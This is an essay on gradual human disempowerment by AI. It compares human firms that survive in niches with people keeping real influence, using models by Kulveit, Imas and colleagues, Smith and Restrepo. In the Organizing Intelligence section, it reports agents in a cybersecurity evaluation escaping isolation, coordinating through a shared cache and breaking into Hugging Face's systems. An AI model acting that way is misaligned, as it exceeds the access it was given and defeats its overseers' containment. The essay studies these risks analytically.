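# Human niches and human influence in accounts of AI-driven disempowerment

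## The difference between surviving and keeping influence

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work and decisions from people. It can happen without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, and contrasted it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, acknowledges in its overview *Gradual disempowerment* that researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is.

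One reason for hope is that people might keep a niche: a market, a kind of work or a place where they can go on operating even though AI is more productive overall. Some economic models predict this. Suppose they are right, and people still run firms with human staff and paying customers in an economy where AI does most of the producing. Have people then escaped disempowerment?

The survival of human-run firms does not necessarily mean that people keep their influence. Influence here means people's continued ability to direct a meaningful share of resources and to make or reverse important decisions. It comes in degrees, whereas a firm with a thousandth of the market has survived just as much as one with half of it. Even if every human-run firm closed, people who owned the AI firms that replaced them might keep a great deal of power.

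### The displacement argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons economies and states serve people at all. Some of those reasons are explicit, such as voting. Others come from need. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, so neither can neglect people for long. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need. Every organization then comes under pressure to replace its people, and those that do eventually displace those that resist.

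Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economic pressure to replace human workers would spread into the institutions that might otherwise contain it. A government could protect human jobs, or public opinion could turn against companies that cut staff. But the companies that profit from replacement will want more favorable laws and public opinion, and their profits will give them growing means to get both.

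Other writers put similar weight on competition. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it probably the most central process in disempowerment. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it, and replacing human managers comes to look inevitable because keeping them costs too much. People end up "on the periphery of their own economic order", an outcome that is still compatible with human survival.

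The displacement step assumes strong competitive selection. A firm with human staff can lose ground to AI-run rivals without disappearing. For it to disappear, the rivals have to beat it in its own market, its customers have to care about whatever the rivals do better, and the rivals have to be able to expand until they cover the whole market. When all three conditions hold, the most productive organizations take the whole market and the others disappear, which economists call winner-take-all competition. In a niche-sustaining model, at least one condition fails in part of the economy, and less productive organizations or workers survive there.

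A model of financial traders, which has nothing to do with AI, shows the difference in a single equation. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) follows two trading behaviours, R and N. Write x for the share of the population that follows R, and π for the payoff of each behaviour. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_R − π_N).

R spreads as long as it earns more than N. Nobody has to plan this, since traders copy what works and capital flows towards it. If R earns more at every value of x, it takes the whole market, which is winner-take-all competition. In the traders' model, however, R's advantage shrinks as R becomes common. The difference in payoffs is θ − kx, where θ is R's advantage when it is rare and k is the rate at which that advantage shrinks as x grows (k stands for the sum of two parameters in the paper). R stops spreading when the difference reaches zero, at x =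 θ/k. Both behaviours persist as long as θ is positive and smaller than k.

If R in the equation stands for AI-run firms and N for human-run firms, human firms survive even if they do not match AI firms in general, as long as the advantage of AI firms runs out before AI firms fill the market. But surviving may leave human firms with very little of that market. With k equal to 1, they keep 40 percent of it when θ is 0.6 and 1 percent when θ is 0.99. They coexist with AI firms in both cases, but have far less influence in the second.

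*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) also finds that human niches can survive, but for a different reason. Finite markets can keep human firms alive beside one giant AI firm, although under other settings the human-only firms vanish.

How strong selection will be is uncertain, and the evidence so far comes from models. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who learn skills from one another and either avoid AI, use it to complement their own skill, or let it substitute for that skill. When individuals compete in a single mixed population, both ways of using AI beat avoiding it, but substitution then outcompetes complementary use. Because complementary use does not sustain itself under these conditions, the paper looks to selection between groups for a remedy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models competition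 among AI variants that differ in how well they serve human aims. The faster selection acts on these variants, the sooner the average human payoff falls below its pre-AI level.

Neither paper measures real firms, but they show that the speed and level of selection change the outcome, so an argument for displacement has to defend a view on each. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume strong selection. A durable niche would therefore be a counterexample to one step of their argument, the claim that organizations that resist will disappear. But their conclusion is about human influence, and showing that a few firms stay in business would not be enough to refute it.

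### Four things "humans survive" can mean

Much of the confusion arises because writers apply the word "survive" to at least four different things: the existence of people or their organizations, the labour share, the ownership share, and real authority.

Survival is the least demanding standard for how humans fare alongside AI. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a human population and an AI population. Some AI systems use their resources to help people, while others use them only to copy themselves. People, in turn, restore AI systems after failures. Lo and Zhao study when both populations last, and they measure how humans fare by population size. They find that AI that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population leaves the AI more exposed to its own failures. This finding is reassuring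 about extinction, but it does not settle who owns anything in the surviving society or who runs it.

The labour share is the fraction of all income that goes to human work. It matters because most people get their claim on what the economy produces through wages, but it is a poor measure of power. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) comes close to equating the two. It defines human economic power as the share of total labour income that people receive, counting the work of AGI (AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do) as labour too. On this definition, human economic power collapses completely as AGI takes over the work. Yet the paper also predicts that power will gather in the hands of those who control AGI-driven production, who may well be people. The collapse it describes is therefore a loss of the power people have as workers.

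The labour share leaves out what people own, which the ownership share measures as the fraction of all wealth that belongs to people. Tom Davidson argues briefly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. On that view, the labour share could fall to zero while humans still received all income.

Real authority is effective control over a decision, as opposed to the formal right to make it. A person can own a company and sign its decisions without being able to judge them or choose differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, raises a version of this worry about teams of people and AI. The concern is with users who come away from an AI with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments that are not really their own. If teams like that outcompete purely human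 labour because they are more efficient, important work may drift away from human values even though every team includes a person, and a count of organizations with people in them would not show the drift.

Some of these quantities can be high while others are low, in almost any combination. Pensioners have no labour income but may own a good deal. A shareholder with a large fortune in a fund may never have influenced any decision by the companies in it. So when a model predicts that human firms persist, it makes sense to check which of the four quantities it computes. It usually computes existence, and sometimes wages as well.

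### Relative, absolute and permanent disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose their place in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich. A niche that pays a decent living prevents absolute disempowerment for the people in it, but they can still be relatively disempowered.

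People whose incomes are rising may still have reason to worry about their shrinking share of the economy, because economic weight can bring influence over rules. Food and medicine are worth the same to them however much others have, but property law, taxes and the protection of the niche itself depend on political decisions, and whoever controls most of the economy has the most to spend on shaping them. If this link is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues think, people in a niche stay prosperous only as long as others find it convenient. If it is weak, relative disempowerment is mainly a matter of status.

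*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) addresses whether the loss is reversible, which neither term covers. It defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic means of restoring it. The paper states that this could happen while people survive and prosper.

Handing decisions to AI does not meet the definition by itself. People delegate constantly, and they can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of a system. But they need working institutions through which they can, in practice, shape the objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that low influence on a given date does not show that the loss is permanent, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain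 why people could not regain their influence. Their account is weakest on measurement. They describe agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated, and it does not specify whose influence counts or over which decisions.

### Two sectors over thirty years

A small calculation shows how far survival and influence can diverge without any disaster. In a hypothetical economy, people run the firms in one sector and AI runs the firms in the other. Each sector initially produces 100 units a year. The human sector grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the growth rate of a rich country in a decent year, and the AI sector grows by 20 percent. These rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

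| Year | Human output | AI output | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 122 | 619 | 16.4% |
| 20 | 149 | 3,834 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 181 | 23,738 | 0.76% |

After thirty years, human output is up 81 percent and, with a constant population, so is output per person in the human sector. There has been no recession, but the human share of the economy has fallen from half to less than one percent. Human output grows 2 percent a year and AI output grows 20 percent, so the ratio of human to AI output is multiplied by 1.02/1.20, or 0.85, each year and halves about every four years and three months. This happens even though human firms do nothing wrong and nobody drives them out of business.

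The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If the AI sector grew by 5 percent a year, the human share after thirty years would still be about 30 percent. The table adds up output at fixed prices. If the things people make became more expensive relative to the things AI makes, the human share of spending would fall more slowly than the human share of output. The table also assumes that the human sector's growth is unaffected by an AI sector more than a hundred times its size, which is optimistic if the two compete for land or energy.

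The growth rates do not determine who owns the AI sector. Treat the output of each sector as the income of its owners, and suppose that people own all of the human sector and 5 percent of the AI sector throughout. Their income rises from 105 to 1,368, a thirteenfold increase, while their share of all income falls from 52.5 to 5.7 percent. That would be spectacular enrichment and relative disempowerment at once. If people own the whole AI sector, their share is 100 percent from beginning to end, and the fate of the human-run firms hardly affects it. (Which people is another matter, since "people" could mean everyone or a few thousand shareholders.)

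AI systems might also come to hold wealth themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the A-corp, and concedes that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. It replies in part that governments could redistribute the returns, and that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This may be right, but it makes ownership depend on political authority, which Kulveit and colleagues expect economic weight to erode.

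The table also doesn't show who decides. Imagine two versions of year 30 in which every number in the table is the same and all the owners are human. In one, the owners can replace the AI that manages their companies, change its objectives and refuse its proposals, and they sometimes do. In the other, they receive the same dividends but approve plans they can't assess, from systems they couldn't switch off without ruining themselves. By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, people in the first version have delegated, while people in the second may have lost their influence for good. The date may matter too. In year 10, human-run firms still produce about a sixth of all output, and people could plausibly use that base to take decisions back. By year 30, that base would be less than a hundredth of output.

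## Human firms in a small market beside a giant AI firm

In *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, some human firms survive because their markets are small. Very capable AI firms in the model become more productive as they grow, but demand limits how far they can grow. In a small market, a team of people can still undercut an AI firm that has no room to expand.

### Why firms stop growing

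Every agent in the model, human or AI, has a score for each task and a separate score for coordination, the ability to work well with others. The main example has two tasks, coding and writing. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two tasks, y₁ and y₂:

L = 2 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone, while someone who scores 5 for both has a competence of 5.

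Output per worker also depends on m, the number of workers in the firm:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y* × 1/(1 + m).

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off, and φ, set at 7/4 in the example, determines how large it gets. The last two terms describe coordination. Each worker builds on what colleagues produce, at a rate that depends on the firm's average coordination score, y*, but also has to spread limited attention over more colleagues as the firm grows. Together the two terms equal (1 + m)^(y* − 1), which falls with firm size whenever y* is below 1.

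So a growing firm gains from the division of labour until coordination costs overtake the gain. One more worker raises output per worker by a proportion φ/(1 + m)² through the division of labour and lowers it by (1 − y*)/(1 + m) through coordination. Setting the two equal gives the best size:

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1.

The best firm has 6 members at a coordination score of 0.75, 34 at 0.95, and 174 at 0.99. Competence does not appear in the formula, so a firm whose members get better at their tasks produces more but has no reason to grow.

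Above 1, the formula no longer applies. The coordination terms rise with size, so a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and only demand can limit its growth. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold supercooperative. They doubt that people could reach it, because human attention is limited, much of what people know is hard to pass on, and employees have their own career interests. Copies of one AI model might avoid all three problems, since they can hand over their complete working state and pursue the same objective.

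AI teams are still well short of the threshold. Estimates by Toby Ord, which the paper cites, imply that doubling a team of AI agents raises its output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though they leave out the value of finishing sooner. The paper also describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared cache and improvised a message board. Some 700 of them then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues consider this a breakdown of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned work. But it also suggests that AI agents can organize in large numbers without anyone arranging it.

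### Teams that beat a better AI

The example has fourteen people. Six are coders with the scores above, and six are writers with the same scores reversed. These twelve specialists all score 0.75 for coordination. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 for coordination. Anyone who stays out of production gets 0.25, which economists call the outside option. Running one copy of an AI costs 1, in the same unit as wages, so someone who earns 4 could pay for four copies.

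Before AI arrives, six coders in their own firm produce 5.0 units each and earn 1.49 each. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both tasks. This raises its competence from 1.8 to 5, output per person to 13.8 and pay to 4.13, although nobody's skills have improved. A coordinator, who looks useless on an individual test, earns 2.41 in a seven-person team with six specialists by making it easier for the others to work together.

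An AI that scores 4 at both tasks and coordinates as well as a coder has, alone, more than twice the competence of any of the fourteen people. Six copies of it produce 11.0 units each, while six people still produce 13.8. The copies gain from dividing up the work, as people do, but combining them leaves their competence at 4 because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

There is some evidence that people complement one another in this way. The research team tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. A person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary abilities did 32 percent better than random pairs.

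The model's assumption that every AI copy has the same profile is easier to doubt. If firms could also rent one AI with a coder's scores and another with a writer's, they could assemble the same kind of team from copies. A human coder would then be worth no more than the copy that could replace them, and a wage of 4.13 would fall to 1.

### Four levels of AI

Firms sell into two markets. In the niche market, buyers pay up to 0.3 per unit for the first units and nothing once output reaches 200. In the large market, which the paper calls the deep market, demand has the same shape but is N times as big. The paper examines what happens as N grows without limit. Before AI, all fourteen people work in the large market.

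The paper then compares four levels of AI. Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination, a much weaker standard than being able to do all the work people do. Supercompetent AI beats every person at both tasks but has not crossed the coordination threshold. Supercooperative AI has crossed the threshold but doesn't beat the best people at their own tasks. Superintelligence has crossed the threshold and also beats the best people at their own tasks.

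| | People only | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI score at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Specialists at work (of 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinators at work (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Coordinator wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

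Everyone keeps their job when minimal AGI arrives, but pay falls by 30 percent for specialists and 46 percent for coordinators. AI firms of about seven copies can produce a unit for 0.20, and because anyone can run more copies, the price in the large market drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Human teams are as productive as before, but their output sells for a third less. All the human workers stay in the large market, while AI-only firms begin to serve the niche.

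With supercompetent AI, the price in the large market falls to 0.0284. Specialists earn less than a tenth of what they earned before AI, and they also move to the niche market. An AI firm at its best size of seven copies now produces about 247 units, but niche buyers would take no more than 200 even for free. AI firms in the niche therefore have to run below their best size, which keeps the price there higher, at 0.0286. The difference is less than one percent, so the niche gives specialists little protection at this stage. They keep their jobs mainly because they accept very low pay. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because a good coordinator raises the output of a whole team of highly productive copies.

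Supercooperative AI is an alternative to supercompetent AI, not a later stage. It scores no better on tasks than minimal AGI, but output per copy keeps rising as a firm grows, so in the limit a single AI firm takes over the large market. Human-only firms continue in the niche alongside firms that mix people and AI. About half of the coordinators' time goes unused because AI has become better at coordination, their only strength.

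Under superintelligence, one giant AI firm again supplies the large market, and its cost per unit tends to zero as it grows. In the niche, a single AI firm would need only 3.66 copies to serve every customer, too few to gain much from scale, so its cost per unit stays near 0.0195. Two teams of six specialists can match that cost as long as each person accepts pay of 0.27. Both coordinators are out of work.

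### What the surviving firms amount to

Humans produce most of the niche's output. Under superintelligence, the two human teams produce 165.3 of its 187.4 units, or 88 percent. By the paper's figures, human-only firms produce 91 percent under supercompetent AI and about 93 percent under supercooperative AI. Someone who looked only at this market would conclude that people were competing well against superintelligence.

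The large market changes the picture. As N grows, its output approaches 200N, so the human share of all output is roughly

165.3 / (187.4 + 200N).

If the large market is ten times the size of the niche, people produce about 8 percent of total output. At a hundred times the size, their share is 0.8 percent, and at a thousand times it is 0.08 percent. The share tends to zero as the large market grows relative to the niche.

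The human share of income shrinks too, though a little more slowly, because output in the niche sells at a higher price. The twelve specialists together earn 3.2, about the cost of three AI copies. When N is 1,000, the paper's formulas imply a giant firm of roughly 1,900 copies. Firms in the model break even, so all their revenue goes to workers or compute, and people would receive about 0.17 percent of it.

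The human share also tends to zero even without a giant firm, as under minimal AGI, where pay is still 2.90. With N at 1,000, human pay there would be about 0.3 percent of all payments. The share shrinks because firms can copy AI without limit while the number of people stays at fourteen. How small it gets in practice depends on how large the AI-served market becomes relative to the human population, which the model does not specify. Demand in the model does not depend on wages, so the large market can keep growing even if people earn almost nothing.

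The fall in a specialist's wage from 4.15 to 0.27 is less alarming in terms of what the niche produces, because each wage buys about 14 units at the price of its time. Measured in AI, however, the wage has collapsed from the price of four copies to about a quarter of the price of one. This is a small example of relative disempowerment. The model contains no housing, land or food, so we can't tell from it whether 0.27 is a comfortable income.

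### How small the market has to stay

The fourteen-person economy is a worked example whose allocations Imas and colleagues calculated numerically. They searched for entrants who could profitably disturb each of the four outcomes and found none, but they did not prove that economies with a finite large market converge to these outcomes. The example also allows fractions of firms, so it can only approximate an industry of whole firms. Under superintelligence, for instance, the AI part of the niche is 0.12 of a firm.

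The result on concentration holds for any technology that meets the paper's assumptions. If AI coordination is below the threshold, every firm's share of total output shrinks toward zero as the market grows, because the industry expands by adding more firms of limited size. Above the threshold, almost all output ends up in firms about as large as the market. The theorem does not cover AI exactly at the threshold. The result shows who supplies most of the market, but not whether the remaining human firms close.

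In a different numerical example, whether human firms survive depends on AI coordination and market size. There is only one market, and people are 10 percent better than AI at the tasks but worse at coordination. At a market size of 1,000 and AI coordination of 1.005, an AI firm dominates the industry, but two small human firms remain. When AI coordination reaches 1.010 at the same market size, no human firms remain. In the limit of a very large market, any AI coordination above 1 is enough to eliminate them.

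Past a certain size, adding people to a firm lowers its output, which limits how much a human team can produce per person. Since each person must also be paid at least the outside wage, anything people make has a minimum cost per unit. A supercooperative AI firm has no such minimum, and its cost per unit keeps falling as its market grows, eventually dropping below the human minimum.

Human firms under supercooperative AI therefore need a market that stays small, and being in a market today does not guarantee their survival if it expands. What separates the niche from the rest of the economy also matters, but the model simply assumes two markets with separate demand. If customers in the niche began to accept the large market's product, or if the giant firm could adapt its product to them cheaply, the human teams would face a competitor with almost no costs.

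Losing the human firms would matter to workers even if the firms were tiny. Imas and colleagues point out that a small employer can hold wages up, so its closure can lower pay more than its share of output would suggest. In the example with one market, people earn about 8 percent more than their outside option just before AI crosses the threshold. In a very large market, they lose that premium as soon as AI crosses the threshold.

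### The wage people can get elsewhere

A small market alone does not protect human firms. Suppose AI is better than any combination of people at every task and at coordination, and a copy costs no more than what a person could earn elsewhere. Any firm could then replace its people with copies and produce more at no extra cost, so no human firm would survive, however small the market. People keep the niche under superintelligence only because they will work for 0.25 while a copy costs 1, which is a case of comparative advantage.

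The human firms keep the small market only narrowly. Their wage of 0.27 is less than 8 percent above the workers' outside option. By the paper's formulas, raising the AI's task scores from 12 to a little over 13 would make it cheaper than the human teams at any wage they would accept. The superintelligence scenario, in which the human firms survive, describes the economy when AI has only just become superintelligent. Imas and colleagues do not consider what happens to human employment if AI improves further. They describe all four outcomes as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

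To study how people lose their work, the paper raises the outside wage from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of a copy. People may then leave gradually or all at once.

On the gradual path, AI replaces human specialists within a single firm. AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI task scores rise from 3 to 3.4. When the path begins, human-only firms have already left the niche market, and a single firm of eleven serves it, made up of 4.58 human specialists and AI copies. The firm employs 2.39 specialists at a task score of 3.15 and none near 3.30. Wages stay at 1 throughout, so the job losses would not show up in pay figures.

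On the sudden path, AI task scores stay at 4 while coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists have work until coordination reaches about 0.852. An AI firm of about eleven copies then becomes cheaper than a human team of six, the human firms disappear, and all the specialists lose their jobs. This happens well below the threshold of 1, so the AI firms that replace the human firms are of quite ordinary size. The improvement that causes this change can be too small to show up on any benchmark.

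With a single type of worker, the paper proves when each pattern occurs. It depends on how output per worker changes with the share of people in the firm. If mixed firms do better than a weighted average of all-human and all-AI firms, people leave gradually. If they do worse, people and AI work in separate firms, and the human firms survive only as long as they produce more per unit of cost:

output per person / outside wage > output per copy / cost of a copy.

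At the tipping point on the sudden path, a person and a copy each produce 13.8 units and cost 1. If the outside wage had stayed at 0.25, a copy would have needed to produce 55 units to displace a person. An AI with task scores of 4 produces less than half of that while its coordination is below 1, so the human firms would have stayed open, at lower pay.

Savings, public benefits or a basic income would raise the outside wage, which would let people refuse bad pay but would also close human firms sooner. A niche that survives because its workers have no better options is evidence of weakness as much as of resilience. People might even be better off if it closed, as long as they had a reliable income instead.

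Imas, in a note on the project, expects AI to affect wages before it affects market structure or employment. That holds in the fourteen-person example with an outside wage of 0.25, where people absorb each improvement in AI through lower pay. Wages also fall first on the sudden path, but they give little warning, falling only about 12 percent before every specialist loses their work at once. The gradual path doesn't fit the expectation, since jobs disappear there while wages stay at 1.

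Early data are mixed as well. The paper reviews studies finding that chatbots have barely changed earnings or hours overall. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, junior employment has fallen by 7.7 to 19 percent, mostly because firms hired less, and starting wages have dropped by 4.2 percent. So for young workers, the effect on jobs is at least as visible as the effect on pay.

### A giant firm without market power

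Under superintelligence, a single firm supplies the whole large market but makes no profit. This follows from how the paper defines equilibrium. A rival may at any time propose to replace the entire industry, and the proposal succeeds if the rival gains and no worker or consumer ends up worse off. Any arrangement that survives this test maximizes total surplus, so the giant firm cannot exploit its position.

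Real monopolists are harder to replace than the one in the model. A firm with almost all of the economy's compute could charge more, buy up suppliers or lobby for rules that suit it, and the political pressure that Kulveit and colleagues worry about would start with such moves. The model therefore probably understates the danger to people in the niche. It may also overstate how large the AI firm would become, because Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to keep any one firm from growing to that size.

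The model also leaves out who owns the AI. Each copy costs 1, which goes to unnamed suppliers of compute. If the fourteen workers owned the computers, the collapse of their wages would matter much less.

Imas, Koh and Legg argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), a companion essay, that coordination thresholds as well as AI's skills set off the economic transformation. As firms grow, who makes decisions inside them could also change. A model that Hitzig (2025) co-authored for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume predicts larger firms and more concentration too, but for a different reason. In the model, AI can write down knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, and it lets a central decision-maker process far more information. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to local managers, who lose autonomy as a result.

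A specialist in a six-person niche team would avoid that kind of centralization, at least while the team lasts, but many people would not be in such teams. Under minimal AGI, when all fourteen people still have jobs and specialists still earn 2.90, more than half of the specialists already work in firms where nearly all their colleagues are copies of an AI.

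## Human work that is not worth automating

The human teams in Google DeepMind's model keep their small market because they accept less pay than a copy of an AI costs. Comparative advantage, the principle behind this, also supports the much broader claim that people will keep jobs throughout the economy even if AI becomes better than they are at everything.

### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, an AI using one unit of computing resources, or compute, produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer.

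Smith gives no figure for the doctor's engineering, so suppose it is worth $50 an hour. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, together they produce $1,050 an hour. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The doctor should therefore see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it, because each hour the AI spends on medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. Economists call this forgone value the opportunity cost. A person has a comparative advantage in whatever work has a lower opportunity cost for them than for the AI.

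The argument works only if AI faces a limit that people don't. With unlimited compute, the AI could do both jobs. Smith proposes compute as this limit, since people don't need chips to think. Smith argues that cheaper chips would not remove the limit, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI and its opportunity cost would keep rising. In a country with an average income of $10 million, people could easily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

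Smith claims that well-paid human jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need, above all energy. If turning energy into more compute were easy, the owners of AI could bid up its price until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles made better use of the urban land and human time that horses required. Smith doubts that energy alone will limit AI, because chip factories are expensive and hard to build, but still favors some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers can use.

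In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that some tasks will remain for people even if AI is better at them, just as a Lionel Messi who was also the world's fastest knitter would stick to football and leave the knitting to others. Susskind adds that the principle does not establish how much of this work there will be or whether anyone could live on it.

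In Smith's example, the doctor's pay depends on what happens to the price of compute as the supply grows. One AI appointment is worth five human ones, so a fifth of a unit of compute can replace the doctor's hour. When compute is worth $2,000 a unit, that fifth costs $400, and nobody would spend $400 to replace a $200 appointment. If compute fell to $500 a unit, that fifth would cost $100, and the doctor could charge no more than that.

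### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo follows that price to its long-run limit. Restrepo assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work using a finite amount of compute, and that compute, though finite at any moment, keeps growing without bound.

The amount of any type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AI can therefore do all work in principle, but a high α can make it wasteful to use AI for some of it. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines need as part of compute. For work such as therapy, Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, which is open to dispute.

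The economy combines all types of work into output with constant returns to scale, so doubling every type of work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute receive what they add to output.

Restrepo then divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Output can't grow indefinitely unless either the amount of bottleneck work or its marginal value also grows indefinitely. Likely examples include producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions and policing. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing, without that work becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

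AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Output must grow without limit as compute increases, because even spreading compute evenly over every type of work would raise output in proportion. If only people did some type of bottleneck work, the amount of it could not keep growing, because the number of people is fixed. Its marginal value would then rise without limit, by the definition of bottleneck work. The cost of using AI for it would not rise, because adding compute never makes a unit of compute more valuable once the technology has settled. Eventually the work would be worth more than the compute needed to do it, and firms would start using AI.

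This appears to contradict comparative advantage, which seems to call for people and AI to specialize in different work. But if they specialized permanently, the economy would produce more and more of what AI makes and a fixed amount of what people make. That is efficient only when growth does not depend on what people make. Trade theory has the same exception, since a very large country can produce both goods while its small partner specializes in one.

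### From multiplying to adding

A made-up economy with 100 workers and two tasks, analysis and repairs, shows what this does to wages. Both tasks are bottlenecks, and output is the square root of the product of the amounts of analysis and repairs. Replacing a worker takes one unit of compute in analysis and four in repairs.

| | No AI | AI does analysis only | AI does both | AI does both, more compute |
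|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output | 50 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 250,100 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 3.8% | 0.04% |

As long as AI can do only analysis, everyone works in repairs. Output is the square root of the product of compute and labour, so adding compute makes each repairer more valuable. People receive half of all income however much compute there is.

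Once AI can do repairs as well, a human repairer is simply a way of saving four units of compute. The 100 workers count as 400 units, which gives the economy the equivalent of 10,400. The best use of these resources is to put half into each task. That yields 5,200 units of analysis and 1,300 units of repairs, and the square root of their product is 2,600. Each unit of compute therefore adds a quarter of a unit of output, and each worker adds four times as much:

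output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × workers).

Compute and labour now add to each other instead of multiplying. Restrepo proves that the same happens in any economy that meets the premises, whatever the original production function. If all work is a bottleneck, output converges to

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is total compute, A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, and H is human compute, the amount of compute it would take to replace everyone's work. For each person, Restrepo counts the most compute-intensive task within their skills, because that is where they save the most.

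The title of Restrepo's paper refers to a consequence of this change, which is that output barely depends on workers even though everyone still has a job. If half the workers in the example left while AI could do only analysis, output would fall by 29 percent. If they left after AI learned repairs, output would fall by 1.9 percent, and in the last column by only 0.02 percent.

### The cap on wages

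In the long run, someone who does the same work as AI earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. They can't earn more, because employers would use AI instead. Competition between employers keeps the wage from falling lower, since a worker paid less than this would be cheaper than the compute.

People who do supplementary work that is not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI. If they earned more than that, firms would find it worthwhile to automate their work. Restrepo explains that so many people are available for such work that its pay is too low to justify using compute. The work is in this strict sense not worth automating, so it gives people a niche that can last indefinitely. But the cost of compute limits what they can earn there, however rich the economy around them becomes.

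The jobs in this niche are also a poor way for people to keep influence. Restrepo's list of likely bottlenecks includes decision making, national security and policing, all of which affect the rest of society. People may continue to work in these areas alongside AI, but the economy can grow without the work that is left to people alone.

Press coverage has made the niche sound larger than the model implies. In the *Fortune* article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Restrepo as arguing that AI won't take over most human work because that work isn't important enough. Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work is supplementary and will stay with people, but the model does not predict how much. If every type of work turns out to be a bottleneck, AI does some of each type.

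Smith and Restrepo disagree about the price of compute. Smith expects its opportunity cost to rise without limit, while in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant, so wages stop growing. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so technology keeps improving and makes both compute and labour more productive. The paper's equation for that economy implies that wages grow with technology, which is closer to Smith's view. But output grows faster than wages because it gains from both better technology and more compute, so workers' share of income still tends to zero.

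### How small the labour share becomes

In the long run, the labour share can't exceed human compute as a share of all compute, human and artificial:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H).

If everyone's work is a bottleneck, workers earn as much in total as it would cost to replace them. If some people instead do supplementary work that is not automated, they earn less than it would cost to replace them, so the labour share is smaller.

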